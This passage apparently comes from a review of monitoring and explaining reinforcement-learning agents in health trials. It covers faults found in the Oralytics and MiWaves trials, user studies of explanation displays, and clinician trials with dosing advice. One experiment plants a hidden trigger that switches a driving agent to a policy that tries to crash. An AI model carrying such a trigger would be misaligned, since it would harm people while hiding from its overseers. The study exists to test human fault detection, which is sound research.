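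A program could easily have caught the blank schedules. Each schedule covers 140 decisions, each with at least a 0.2 chance of a prompt, so the chance that a correct schedule is blank is at most $0.8^{140}$, which is practically zero. A program could therefore flag every blank schedule as an error, but someone had to see the problem before anyone thought of writing that rule.

On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed several people who had enrolled fraudulently, but the agent didn't receive the change. Its list of active participants no longer matched the controller's, and some people got treatments chosen for others. The developers fixed both programs within a day. None of the published MiWaves checks compares the two lists. Counting prompts wouldn't have revealed the mix-up, because exchanging two people's treatments leaves the total unchanged. If each person has a 0.5 probability of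 getting a prompt, half of the exchanges don't change what either person gets. The error probably did little harm on day one of a messaging trial, before the agent had learned anything from its participants, but the same error with drug doses could be fatal.

Travel caused another MiWaves fault. If a participant crossed into a new time zone and missed a self-report, the controller skipped that decision and the agent received empty or duplicate data. This affected fewer than 3% of decisions, so the team excluded those data and postponed fixing the cause until after the trial. But an empty response also stopped the agent from updating the time of day for that person, so later decisions used the wrong time. The developers fixed the time-of-day error within two business days by labelling each request as morning or evening.

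The memory failures were the most disruptive. The MiWaves controller and agent shared one cloud computer, and twice it ran so low on memory that the controller malfunctioned and the agent and its database crashed. One crash interrupted the daily update. The agent restarted with its old parameters and completed the update the following day. The team added memory and set up an email alert for high usage. The alert went off once more before the trial ended, and the team added memory again. Ghosh and colleagues recommend running each program in a separate container with its own share of memory, so that one can't crash the others.

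### Which display would have shown each fault

| Fault | Noticed by | Time to repair | Quantity that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics agent down | Automatic check | Available again the next day | Hours since the last new schedule |
| Lost database connection | Automatic check | Not reported | Share of decisions made by fallback |
| Too many requests | Automatic check | Not reported | Requests per minute; missing inputs per participant |
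| Blank schedules | Staff | Next business day | Prompts on phones beside prompts the agent assigned |
| Treatment for the wrong person | Not reported | Within one day | Participant's identifier at the choice and on delivery |
| Skipped decisions after travel | Not reported | Left until after the trial | Decisions made beside decisions due |
| Wrong time of day | Not reported | Two business days | The agent's time of day beside the phone's clock |
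| Low memory | Crashes, then an automatic alert | Not reported; missed update completed the next day | Memory in use; time of the last successful update |

Most of these quantities come from comparing two programs' records of the same event. For example, on a morning with 24 active participants, the controller should list 24 people, the agent should return 24 schedules and, once everyone has opened the app, 24 phones should each hold a schedule. If only 9 phones do, someone with no knowledge of Thompson sampling can see that something is wrong.

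A plot of the agent's beliefs would have shown almost none of these faults. The memory crash would have appeared as one flat day in a line that normally changes daily. Both Oralytics outages fell between Sunday updates, so its weekly line would have looked normal. The blank schedules and the exchanged treatments arose after the agent had made its choice. When the time of day was wrong, the agent would have learned from mislabelled data, and its beliefs would have looked as orderly as correct ones.

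Ghosh and colleagues report that both teams rebuilt the agent's parameters after each update and matched them to the logs. This is good evidence that the learning rule worked as written. However, a rebuild from stored data repeats any error in those data, so this check would not have revealed the wrong time of day.

The 2024 monitoring paper doesn't list the most damaging Oralytics fault, the incorrectly saved data of seven participants. This fault affected 9% of the participants, far more than the 2% of participant-days in the list of faults, and was a red fault by the team's own definition. The published checks include one for errors in saving data, but a program can save the wrong value without raising an error. To detect this, the team would have had to compare saved values with the original readings during the trial.

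### A suspiciously quiet alarm

Neither trial ever recorded an unreasonable number of prompts. For MiWaves that is odd. A participant had 14 decisions in seven days, so the alarm should go off if at least 12 of them led to a prompt, or at least 12 did not. If the probability of a prompt was always 0.5, a correct program would do this by luck in

$$2 \times \frac{91 + 14 + 1}{2^{14}} \approx 1.3\%$$

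of participant-weeks. With 122 people and four separate weeks each, that comes to about six false alarms, and the chance of none is about 0.2%. If the agent had settled on the upper limit of 0.8 for someone, the alarm should have gone off for that person in 45% of weeks.

One possible explanation is that the probability of a prompt varied between each person's decisions, which would make extreme weeks rarer. For example, if it were 0.8 every morning and 0.2 every evening, we would expect only about one false alarm in the trial. The team may also have counted only alarms that turned out to be real faults, or the check may not have worked as described. Developers can test the check before a trial by creating a fictitious participant who gets a prompt at every decision and seeing whether the email arrives.

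### How much the two trials prove

This evidence is the developers' own account of two trials, with no comparison group without monitoring. It shows that such faults happen in practice and that the fallbacks ran when needed. Trella and colleagues also conclude that critical issues would have gone undetected without the monitoring systems. That may be true of a single participant's missing app data, but somebody would surely have soon noticed that the whole agent was down. The paper doesn't report how many alarms were false. The repair times seem to start when someone found the fault, so they don't show how long participants had already been affected.

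Participants can't be relied on to notice delivery errors. Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues (2025) found in *It felt more real* that MiWaves users were generally happy with the timing and frequency of messages. But a person who gets a message meant for someone else, or no message, has no way of knowing that anything went wrong.

### Newer deployments

LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial for people with high blood pressure. When a participant arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, an agent decides whether to send a reminder to use an app about low-salt food. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) describe how the team monitored this agent in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*. The agent updates its rule for each participant only twice, after two and four months, so an analyst could read an automatic report on every update. The team also fitted the same model on its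 own computers and compared the results with those from the cloud. Monitoring revealed a data-collection fault caused by software updates, and the team fixed it within days. The researchers note that a trial with more frequent updates might have to automate the review.

They also made a calibration plot, which groups decisions by their intended probability in steps of 0.05 and shows how often the system actually sent a notification in each group. Three groups deviated significantly from the middle of their range, which the team considered acceptable. With 20 groups and 95% intervals, a correct program would produce three or more such deviations about one time in 13. Comparing with the middle of the range can also raise false alarms. If all decisions between 0.80 and 0.85 had a probability of exactly 0.80, that group would look wrong after about 1,000 decisions. Comparing each group with its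 average intended probability avoids this.

Oralytics and MiWaves could have used the same plot by counting deliveries on participants' phones. Blank schedules would have lowered the actual rate in every group. Swapped treatments would have lowered the rate in groups with a high intended probability and raised it in groups with a low one. The plot needs many decisions, though, so it would have been too slow to catch a mix-up that lasted a day.

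*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to monitor an agent that will send activity suggestions to about 75 cardiac rehabilitation patients for 36 weeks. The trial, ADAPT, was due to start in fall 2026. The team will track late data, the construction of states, weekly updates, action probabilities and every use of a fallback. If one part of an update fails, the agent will keep the last validated version of that part. It could then run with some parts from this week and others from last week, so the log should record each part's version. Late data deserve particular attention because the simulator the team used to choose the agent doesn't fully reproduce them.

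This monitoring mainly checks whether the system works as built. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends that teams also track outcomes, subgroup results and how often people override the agent, and that they review the agent or return to an earlier version if these change a lot. The published alarm lists for Oralytics and MiWaves include no checks on brushing, cannabis use or differences between groups. Suppose the Oralytics agent cut its prompts to older participants from 50% of decisions to 30%. Its alarm for a week without prompts would go off about once every 150 weeks for each of them, but a simple chart of prompts by age group would show the change within a few weeks.

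## Experiments on whether explanations help people find faults and choose agents

Staff on the Oralytics trial found the blank schedules by looking at a dashboard. That doesn't show how often people find faults this way, or whether they would have found the same faults without the dashboard. To test this, researchers need agents with known faults and a comparison group that gets a different display or none. Several teams have run such experiments, mostly with video games and simulated driving. The results depend heavily on what participants had to do.

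### Seven outcomes

In the earlier fluid-dose example, a discount factor wrongly set to 0.3 made the agent give a large first dose, which harms the lungs two hours later. A researcher could test a display of this agent in seven ways.

| Outcome | A participant's answer |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "The display was clear and detailed." |
| Trust | "I would rely on this agent." |
| Predicting the next action | "It will give a large dose." |
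| Naming the strategy | "It tries to raise blood pressure within the hour." |
| Finding the fault | "It ignores the harm to the lungs in hour 3." |
| Repairing the fault | "Set the discount factor to 0.9." |
| Choosing an agent | "Use the other version for these patients." |

People can do well on several of these tasks and still miss the fault. A participant might correctly predict a large dose every time, because the agent always gives one, and still consider it good treatment. Someone who notices the neglected harm may still repair the wrong thing, since a reward that leaves out the lungs would produce the same behavior as the actual fault. To choose between agents, a participant needs to know how each agent's strategy affects patients, which an explanation of the agent's reasons doesn't include.

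A display does harm if it makes people trust the faulty version of an agent more, even if they like the display. Gyevnar and Towers object that researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it well, without testing it on the task it was meant for. Ratings may also depend on how the questions are worded and what kind of people answer them.

### Planted faults and mutant agents

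Researchers need to know the truth about an agent to score participants' answers as right or wrong, so they usually create the fault themselves. Some give the agent an odd reward, and others hide part of its input, change its environment after training, or switch it to a second policy when a certain event occurs.

Dodge (2022), in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, adapts mutation testing, a software engineering method in which programmers deliberately put small errors into working code to see whether their tests catch them. Dodge instead alters a trained neural network, for instance by adding noise to chosen layers, to produce "mutant" agents of different quality. Ten people then ranked six mutants that played a larger version of tic-tac-toe. A ranking can be scored by how many agents are in the correct position and how far the others are from theirs.

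Dodge also proposes measuring an explanation's "resolution", by analogy with a microscope, as the smallest difference in quality that people can detect with its help. This would be useful to a hospital, which is more likely to be choosing between two similar dosing agents than between a good one and a terrible one. The ten participants ranked the mutants well overall but had difficulty with close pairs. Because they all had the same three explanations, the study can't show how well they would have done without them. A procedure can matter as much as a display. In a related experiment with ten known bugs, people who used after-action review found 23% of them and people who didn't found 8%, although both groups saw the same explanations.

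### Asking for clips instead of watching a fixed selection

ASQ-IT lets a user request video clips of an agent by choosing conditions from drop-down menus. The program turns the request into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, and searches recorded episodes for matching stretches. A hospital version might offer clips that begin with low blood pressure and in which the patient gets no vasopressor until the pressure recovers:

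$$(\text{low} \wedge \text{no drug}) \wedge X(\text{no drug}\ \,U\ \,\text{recovered})$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $X$ means "from the next step", and $U$ means "until".

Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) tested ASQ-IT on an agent that drives a car on a simulated four-lane highway. The car behaves normally until it is in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. A second policy then takes over and tries to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had all taken a course in AI or machine learning had to find this trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five could watch up to 40 clips that HIGHLIGHTS had selected by the gap between action values.

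Participants first watched two clips of the fault and suggested possible triggers, then used their tool to check their suggestions. They scored 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several guesses, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) gives each person's scores. The two papers cover the same 13 people, so they count as one experiment.

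| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Fixed clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after the two example clips | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People whose final answer was exactly right | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The final scores are weak evidence for the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues see in ASQ-IT. If the tool made no difference, randomly dividing these 13 people into groups of eight and five would put at most one of the five successful people in the smaller group 32% of the time.

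From the first score to the second, the ASQ-IT group improved, while the group with fixed clips got worse. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since the final answer had to be a single trigger and could no longer earn 2 points. But three of the five also had the right trigger and gave it up for a more general one. The interviews suggest that they lacked a way to test their guesses. To find out whether lane 2 matters, someone needs to see the car above another car in a different lane. ASQ-IT users could ask for such a clip, while the others had to hope that one would come up. One of the others said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help, "because I need to refute".

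The design also favored ASQ-IT, because both parts of the trigger were options in its menus. Some participants suspected the car's speed, which the menus did not include. If speed had been the trigger, no query could have isolated it. Likewise, a hospital tool without a menu entry for kidney function would do little to help users find a fault that affects only patients with kidney failure.

In a separate usability test, 40 online workers matched queries with clips or descriptions. They got about 90% right on four of the six questions, and most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring a constraint. This is good evidence that people without training in logic can use the menus, but the workers didn't have to find any faults.

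### Better ratings without better diagnosis

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) also used a highway simulator. It starts from a crash and looks for changes to the car's last five actions that would have prevented it. An evolutionary algorithm favors sequences with small, late changes that still work if the other cars behave differently. It found at least one such sequence for 89% of 247 crashes. On average, these sequences also avoided the crash in 85% of simulations with different traffic.

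Sixty online participants then studied ten crashes with explanations. One group saw only which action to change, and the other also saw what the car should have done instead. Afterwards, both groups tried to diagnose nine new crashes without explanations.

| | Action and alternative shown | Only the action shown |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Found a correction that prevented the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

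These percentages are consistent with 30 people, and so 270 answers, per group. The first row would then be 115 correct answers against 114. With that many answers, the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to about eight percentage points, but probably not a large one.

People who saw the alternatives still rated their explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt more confident that they understood the agent. Each of these four differences was statistically significant on its own, but none would remain so after a strict correction for testing eight ratings. Gajcin and Dusparic find the added confidence worrying, because it could lead people to use an agent they don't understand.

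They suggest that the task was too complex for non-experts, who had to connect several states and actions with the outcome. The low scores are consistent with that, but the experiment included no experts and no simpler version of the task, so the data can't rule out other reasons. The test itself may have contributed, because participants had to apply what they learned from ten crashes to new ones, whereas a developer would see the explanation while examining the crash. The groups' explanations also came from the same program and marked the same action, so there was little reason to expect one group to find it more often. A group with no explanations would have shown whether both kinds helped.

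As with the insulin doses, finding a better action for one crash doesn't prove the agent made a mistake, because another car may have done something unusual.

### Pictures of what the agent expected

The clearest success in finding faults comes from Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. A world model is a network that predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings. The researchers trained a second one that runs backwards:

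$$\text{forward: } \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

A user names the action the agent should have taken. The forward model predicts the result of that action, and the reverse model generates a picture of the state that would normally have come before that result. Singh and colleagues present this picture as the situation in which the agent would have done what the user wanted.

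In the experiment, agents made coffee in a game world from ingredients such as lava. The researchers deliberately trained each agent to handle only one fixed layout, then moved, blocked or removed an object. Seventy online participants watched the agents fail and chose a cause from 16 combinations of an object and a change. All of them saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the generated pictures next to the snapshots.

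| Change to the surroundings | Correct with the pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Object not needed for the recipe removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

Guessing would give about 6%. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, and the people who had pictures took no longer to answer.

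The contribution of the pictures is less certain. An agent that has seen only one kitchen will expect that kitchen, so the generated picture is close to a photograph of the room before someone changed it. Participants could find the change by comparing two pictures, without learning anything about how the agent chooses. The comparison group had no picture of the original room. If a third group had received an ordinary "before" photograph, the researchers could have measured how much more the reverse model helps.

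The fault was also in the room, while the agent acted as it had been trained to. This kind of failure matters in practice. For example, a dosing agent might fail after a hospital changes the units of a laboratory value, and a display of the values it expected could quickly reveal the problem. But the experiment doesn't show whether such pictures would help with faults in the agent itself, such as a wrong reward or discount factor.

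People who saw the pictures were more satisfied, found the task less demanding and reported more trust. Singh and colleagues had predicted higher trust in the agent and count this as a success, although the agent had failed or worked inefficiently in every scenario. If participants were rating the agent rather than the error report, the pictures should have lowered their trust. The researchers also hope users could rearrange the agent's surroundings based on the pictures to help it succeed, but they didn't test this.

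### Understanding a strategy and choosing an agent

Two experiments with Pac-Man agents measured whether people understood an agent's strategy and whether they chose the right agent. In the first, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, trained three agents. One earned the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost points when a ghost caught it. The 133 online participants watched short clips of each agent, chosen either at random or by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-duplicates. Half also saw a heat map over each clip.

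Participants marked the objects that mattered most to each agent. They gained a point for each correct object and lost a point for each wrong one. They also chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, a task in which random guessing would be correct half the time.

| Clips | Average score for marking objects | Right agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with heat maps | 0.73 | 65% |
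| Selected | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected, with heat maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Selecting the clips helped with both tasks, although among people who had heat maps, the improvement in choosing an agent could be due to chance. The heat maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. With random clips, they may even have made people worse at marking objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement, but this drop would have been significant in a test for a decline. Perhaps people took bright patches in unimportant moments as signs of the agent's aims. Many seem to have ignored the heat maps, since fewer than one in three of their written reasons mentioned the highlighting.

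The second experiment, reported in *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), replaced heat maps with altered game screens. A network changes a screen as little as possible so that the agent should take a different action. For example, if Pac-Man takes a detour, but the altered screen shows that it would go straight to a pill if a ghost weren't there, a viewer can conclude that the agent is avoiding the ghost.

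The analysis covered 81 online participants in three groups. All of them saw five important states per agent, again selected by HIGHLIGHTS. The first group saw nothing else, the second also saw altered screens from an older method, and the third also saw altered screens from the new method. The groups averaged 0.80, 1.18 and 1.65, respectively, out of three points for identifying what mattered to each agent. But they did about equally well at choosing which agent would survive longer or earn more points.

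The researchers attribute this to participants' lack of expertise in the game. People often assume that the agent that survives longest also scores highest, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. This explanation is plausible and would apply even more to medicine, where someone can understand that an agent prioritizes blood pressure without knowing whether patients live longer as a result. But the main analysis compares groups with similar Pac-Man experience, so it doesn't test the explanation. A direct test would compare good players with beginners, or tell half the participants how many points each strategy usually earns.

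The 2021 results offer some indirect evidence about the role of expertise. Online workers chose better when they saw selected clips, so people without special expertise can improve at this task. In the 2023 study, everyone already saw selected states, so the altered screens could add less. In the 2021 comparison of agents, 17 participants had studied or researched AI, and those who saw heat maps did better than those who didn't. That fits the idea that expertise helps people use an explanation, but each group had only four or five of these participants, the analysis was unplanned, and people who know about AI don't necessarily know Pac-Man.

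Two features of the 2023 experiment make its positive result less certain. Of the 30 people who started in each group, the researchers excluded seven from the group with the new method and none from the group without altered screens. One ground for exclusion, never looking at an altered screen, could apply only to people who had them, so the exclusions may have removed inattentive people from one group but not the other. The altered screens were also often wrong. When the researchers gave such screens to the three agents, the agents took the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time. Participants may have learned which object mattered because it kept changing, even if the agent would not have acted as described in the caption.

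Satisfaction was also lower with the altered screens than without them, despite the better scores. Huber and colleagues suggest extra mental effort and poor image quality as reasons. Several participants complained of visual artifacts, which supports the second.

### Measuring performance directly

Gyevnar and Towers propose five measures to use instead of ratings when evaluating explanations for debugging. The experiments above help illustrate a weakness in each measure.

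- **Predicting the next action** is easy to score, but people may guess it without understanding anything.
- **Identifying the goal** from a list requires several agents trained with different rewards, much like the Pac-Man agents.
- **Predicting the next sub-goal**, such as "cross the nearest bridge", suits long episodes, but researchers don't agree on what counts as a sub-goal.
- **Saying what would have to change** for the agent to act differently is easy to check, but finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing.
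- **Time taken** is easy to record and very noisy.

If an explanation contains the answer to the test question, participants can copy it. This rules out many natural pairings of explanations and questions, such as showing participants altered game screens and then asking what would have to change. Gajcin and Dusparic avoided the problem by removing the explanations before the test, which made their test harder than real debugging. Singh and colleagues kept the explanations visible, and the pictures nearly revealed the answer.

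None of the five measures requires people to find an unknown fault or repair one. A participant could get full marks by predicting every action of the agent whose discount factor was wrong, without identifying the fault. The benchmark that Rachum and colleagues planned in 2026 would be closer to a developer's work, because it would measure how much explanations help fix deliberately broken agents.

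### How much the experiments support

Across these experiments, people's ratings were a poor guide to their performance. A dash means that the researchers didn't measure the outcome.

| What people received | Ratings | Naming the strategy | Finding the fault | Repairing it | Choosing an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips on request instead of fixed clips | Higher | – | Unclear | – | – |
| Alternative actions | Higher on some questions | – | No difference | No difference | – |
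| Pictures of the expected state | Higher | – | Better | – | – |
| Selected clips instead of random ones | Higher for one task | Better | – | – | Better without heat maps |
| Heat maps | No gain | No gain | – | – | No clear gain |
| Altered game screens | Lower | Better | – | – | No gain |

Only the highway experiment with alternative actions measured repair, and its participants had to propose a correction for one crash rather than for the agent. The 2026 test of cause-and-effect graphs by Zhang and colleagues measured prediction.

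Most of these groups are too small to detect moderate benefits. If an explanation raises the share of people who find a particular fault from 40% to 60%, an experiment would need about 95 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Giving each person several faults to find reduces the number of people needed, but the faults have to be different enough to count as separate evidence.

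The participants were students or online workers, and the tasks took minutes. Pac-Man and highway driving suited them because anyone can tell that getting caught by a ghost or crashing a car is bad. In intensive care, doctors disagree about the right dose, so a strange action is much harder to recognize as a fault. Developers can spend days on one agent, change its inputs and read its code, so they might get far more out of the same display than these participants did.

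Participants in the fault-finding experiments also knew that something had gone wrong, whereas developers reviewing a new agent don't know whether it has a fault. Suppose one agent in ten has a serious fault, and reviewers using a certain display reject 80% of the faulty agents and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 agents, they would reject 35, only eight of them faulty, and approve two that are faulty. If every agent in an experiment is broken, researchers can measure the 80% but not the 30%. They can measure both by mixing sound agents with the mutants and not telling participants how many of each there are.

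## Whether displays improve decisions by operators and clinicians

Participants in the Pac-Man and highway experiments had little to lose if they misjudged an agent. In a hospital, two kinds of decisions carry real risk. A committee or operator decides whether an agent may advise on all future patients, and whether to stop it later. A doctor decides whether to follow a recommendation for a particular patient.

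A display may help with one of these decisions but not the other. Suppose a display shows that an agent ignores kidney function. A doctor whose patient has failing kidneys can reject an excessive dose without knowing anything else about the agent. The committee has to estimate how often, across patients, the agent will make this mistake and how often doctors will catch it.

*Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* (2026) separates the review of a system's design from the review of its individual recommendations. A physiotherapist first examined the overall design of a system that plans exercise games for stroke patients, including its states, actions, rewards and policy, and then judged its recommendations in 72 cases, choosing an action each time before seeing the system's choice. Most clinical studies include only the case-by-case review.

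### Three operators and one headline figure

Maher and colleagues come closest to testing the decision to keep an agent running. They interviewed three marketing professionals for 45 minutes each about their mobile-game dashboard. The professionals knew A/B tests well but had little practical experience with contextual bandits. All three said they would let the bandit continue, relying only on the figure at the top left, which showed the percentage by which the bandit had outperformed the original offer.

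A column called "expected benefit" showed each offer's value gain, the estimated loss if the bandit could not use that offer. The interviewees understood that the column compared the offer with something, but none could work out what, even after extensive prompting. They first guessed the original offer, but then noticed that the original offer itself had a nonzero value in the column. They did agree on which two offers were best, using this column and other charts.

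All three were willing to keep the bandit running without the significance figures they requested or the number of observations, which two of them wanted. In the clinic example, the agent's success rate was 51% and the estimate for "always A" was 50%, so the same headline figure would be 2%, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 4%.

The three interviewees may have been right to keep the bandit running, and nobody showed them one that should have been stopped. Their agreement is also weak evidence about other operators. If only 37% of such people would keep the bandit, three of them would still all keep it 5% of the time.

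Maher and colleagues conclude that careful presentation can let non-experts manage complex systems. Their evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that people can find a headline figure and will act on it. The designers ordered the figures by importance, so their choice of the top one may have affected the decision more than all the charts below it.

### Clinicians using the AI Clinician Explorer

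*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) tested the AI Clinician Explorer, which displays a patient's history next to the AI Clinician's recommended doses. The 24 participants were 15 senior intensive-care doctors, three doctors in specialist training and six advanced practice providers. Each thought aloud while making decisions for four patients whose data came from real records. For both fluids and vasopressors, they chose to start or increase the treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

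Each participant saw four displays in the same order:

1. The patient's data without any AI recommendation.
2. The data with a recommendation in words.
3. The recommendation with a chart of the measurements that most influenced how the AI Clinician classified the patient.
4. The recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments, their scores and how often doctors had used them.

Participants chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with each of the three AI displays, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. Each display had 24 decisions, so the difference is about two per display. Agreement was bound to be fairly low because the researchers picked cases where the AI Clinician disagreed with what doctors usually did.

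The explanations had a clearer effect on ratings. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the chart of influential measurements than with words alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. Growing familiarity with the system may explain some of these increases, since the explanations always came later.

The recordings showed four patterns. Seven participants ignored the AI, although it sometimes made them doubt themselves. Three either followed a recommendation completely or made their own decision, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve negotiated, taking some parts of the advice and changing or delaying others. A simple agreement rate does not measure this kind of influence. One of the twelve decided to follow a recommendation to start vasopressors, then noticed that the patient had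 received no fluids and added some. Another wanted to give fluids first and start the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the fluids didn't work.

Participants mostly trusted the AI to the same degree for every type of patient. Uniform trust is a weakness if an agent is reliable for most patients but dangerous for a few.

Participants noticed problems with the agent as a whole. One doctor said the third-highest of its five fluid levels, 75 ml over four hours, was "like sprinkling water on her". Eleven wanted bedside tests, such as ultrasound, that the AI had no access to. These comments would be useful to a committee deciding whether to deploy the agent. Several participants also said they would form their overall opinion of such a tool before using it, by reading how its developers had validated it.

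The study had no agreed right answer for any patient, so it shows how the displays affected choices and opinions, but not whether the choices improved.

### Explanations and prescribed doses

A larger experiment separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. The first four patients were for practice. For the other 12, doctors saw the patient's data alone or with one of three additions. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each addition changed the prescribed doses.

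| Added to the patient's data | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses other doctors gave similar patients | 70 | 0.04 |
| The AI Clinician's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| The AI Clinician's dose with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 on average, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

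The explanation was weak, though. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average of their assigned group. This helps a doctor see why the AI Clinician put the patient in that group, but not why it recommended that dose. The chart of influential measurements in the AI Clinician Explorer had the same limitation. A display of the expected consequences of different doses might have more effect.

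A larger shift in dose isn't necessarily an improvement, because an explanation that persuaded doctors to give a dangerous dose would also count as highly influential in this experiment.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, labeled each recommendation as safe or unsafe in advance, so they could count both the unsafe recommendations doctors let through and the safe ones they stopped. In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 doctors each treated six patients. For each patient, the doctors chose doses, saw a recommendation from a fictitious AI, and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

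The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If requests for a senior opinion also count as catching the error, the first figure rises to 92%. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, which does not include such requests, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with 29%.

Suppose a hospital's agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are unsafe. At these rates, doctors would let 17 unsafe doses through and stop 261 safe ones. About three in four of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Rejecting safe advice does little harm if the doctor's own plan is equally good, but it reduces any benefit from the agent. Doctors in practice might also miss more unsafe doses than the participants did, because the errors in the experiment were extreme and nobody had to hurry.

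After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted an unsafe dose they had intended to stop.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analyzed where 19 of these doctors looked. The AI's screen showed four explanations together: the difference in action value between the recommended dose and the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the most important inputs, and the most influential training examples. Doctors' eyes rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For a single explanation, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance.

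The researchers found no sign that explanations "rescued" the doctors from unsafe advice. Attention to the explanations rose by 25%, from 75 to 94, while attention to the whole screen rose by 37%. The 19 doctors were too few to establish whether attention to the explanations rose about as much as attention to the rest of the screen, and the researchers acknowledge that the study lacked the power to detect a difference. Nobody did the task without explanations, so the study can't show whether they helped.

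Doctors also didn't look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice. Perhaps they recognized a bad dose from what they already knew about the patient, which would explain why they could catch most extreme doses without investigating how the AI had arrived at them.

### Doctors who improved on poor advice

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested whether advice improves decisions in difficult cases. Their system compares the patient with similar past patients and recommends whichever of twelve treatment plans has the lowest estimated mortality. It isn't a reinforcement-learning agent.

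They first evaluated the system on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), but it was 2.98 points lower among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. That deficit could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. A committee that looked only at the overall figure would miss this drop, just as the marketing professionals could miss a badly served group of players if they looked only at their headline figure.

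In the experiment, 228 US critical-care physicians each made decisions in four to six complex cases, including one case without AI. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Display | Optimal treatment chosen | Expected result if doctors had always followed the display |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
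| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the AI displays differed significantly from no AI. The nine-point gain with a single recommendation is promising but could be due to chance. The single recommendation did significantly better than the list of options to avoid, even though its advice was often poor.

Doctors seem to have used the poor recommendations as a starting point. The treatments form a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels, and when the recommendation was poor, doctors who chose a plan next to it did much better than those who chose one further away. A few participants wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient. Starting from a poor recommendation probably helps only if it is nearly right, because there may be no good plan next to a treatment that is wrong in every respect.

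The results also show why a committee has to know how people will use a system before deciding whether to deploy it. This system's own recommendations were worse than unaided doctors' decisions in complex cases, so it shouldn't treat such patients automatically, but it might help if doctors use its recommendations as advice.

Even a display without a recommendation can affect treatment. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) showed 25 physicians different kinds of AI information about complex sepsis cases. For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. If the displays had no effect, a count this low in the group without AI would still occur about 6% of the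 time. According to the paper, hospitals have not adopted any AI system that recommends sepsis treatments, so the evidence comes from past or simulated patients.

### What the law asks of a human reviewer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification, which would cover most dosing agents. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The system must also log events automatically. For medical devices, these requirements take effect in August 2027 at the earliest. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

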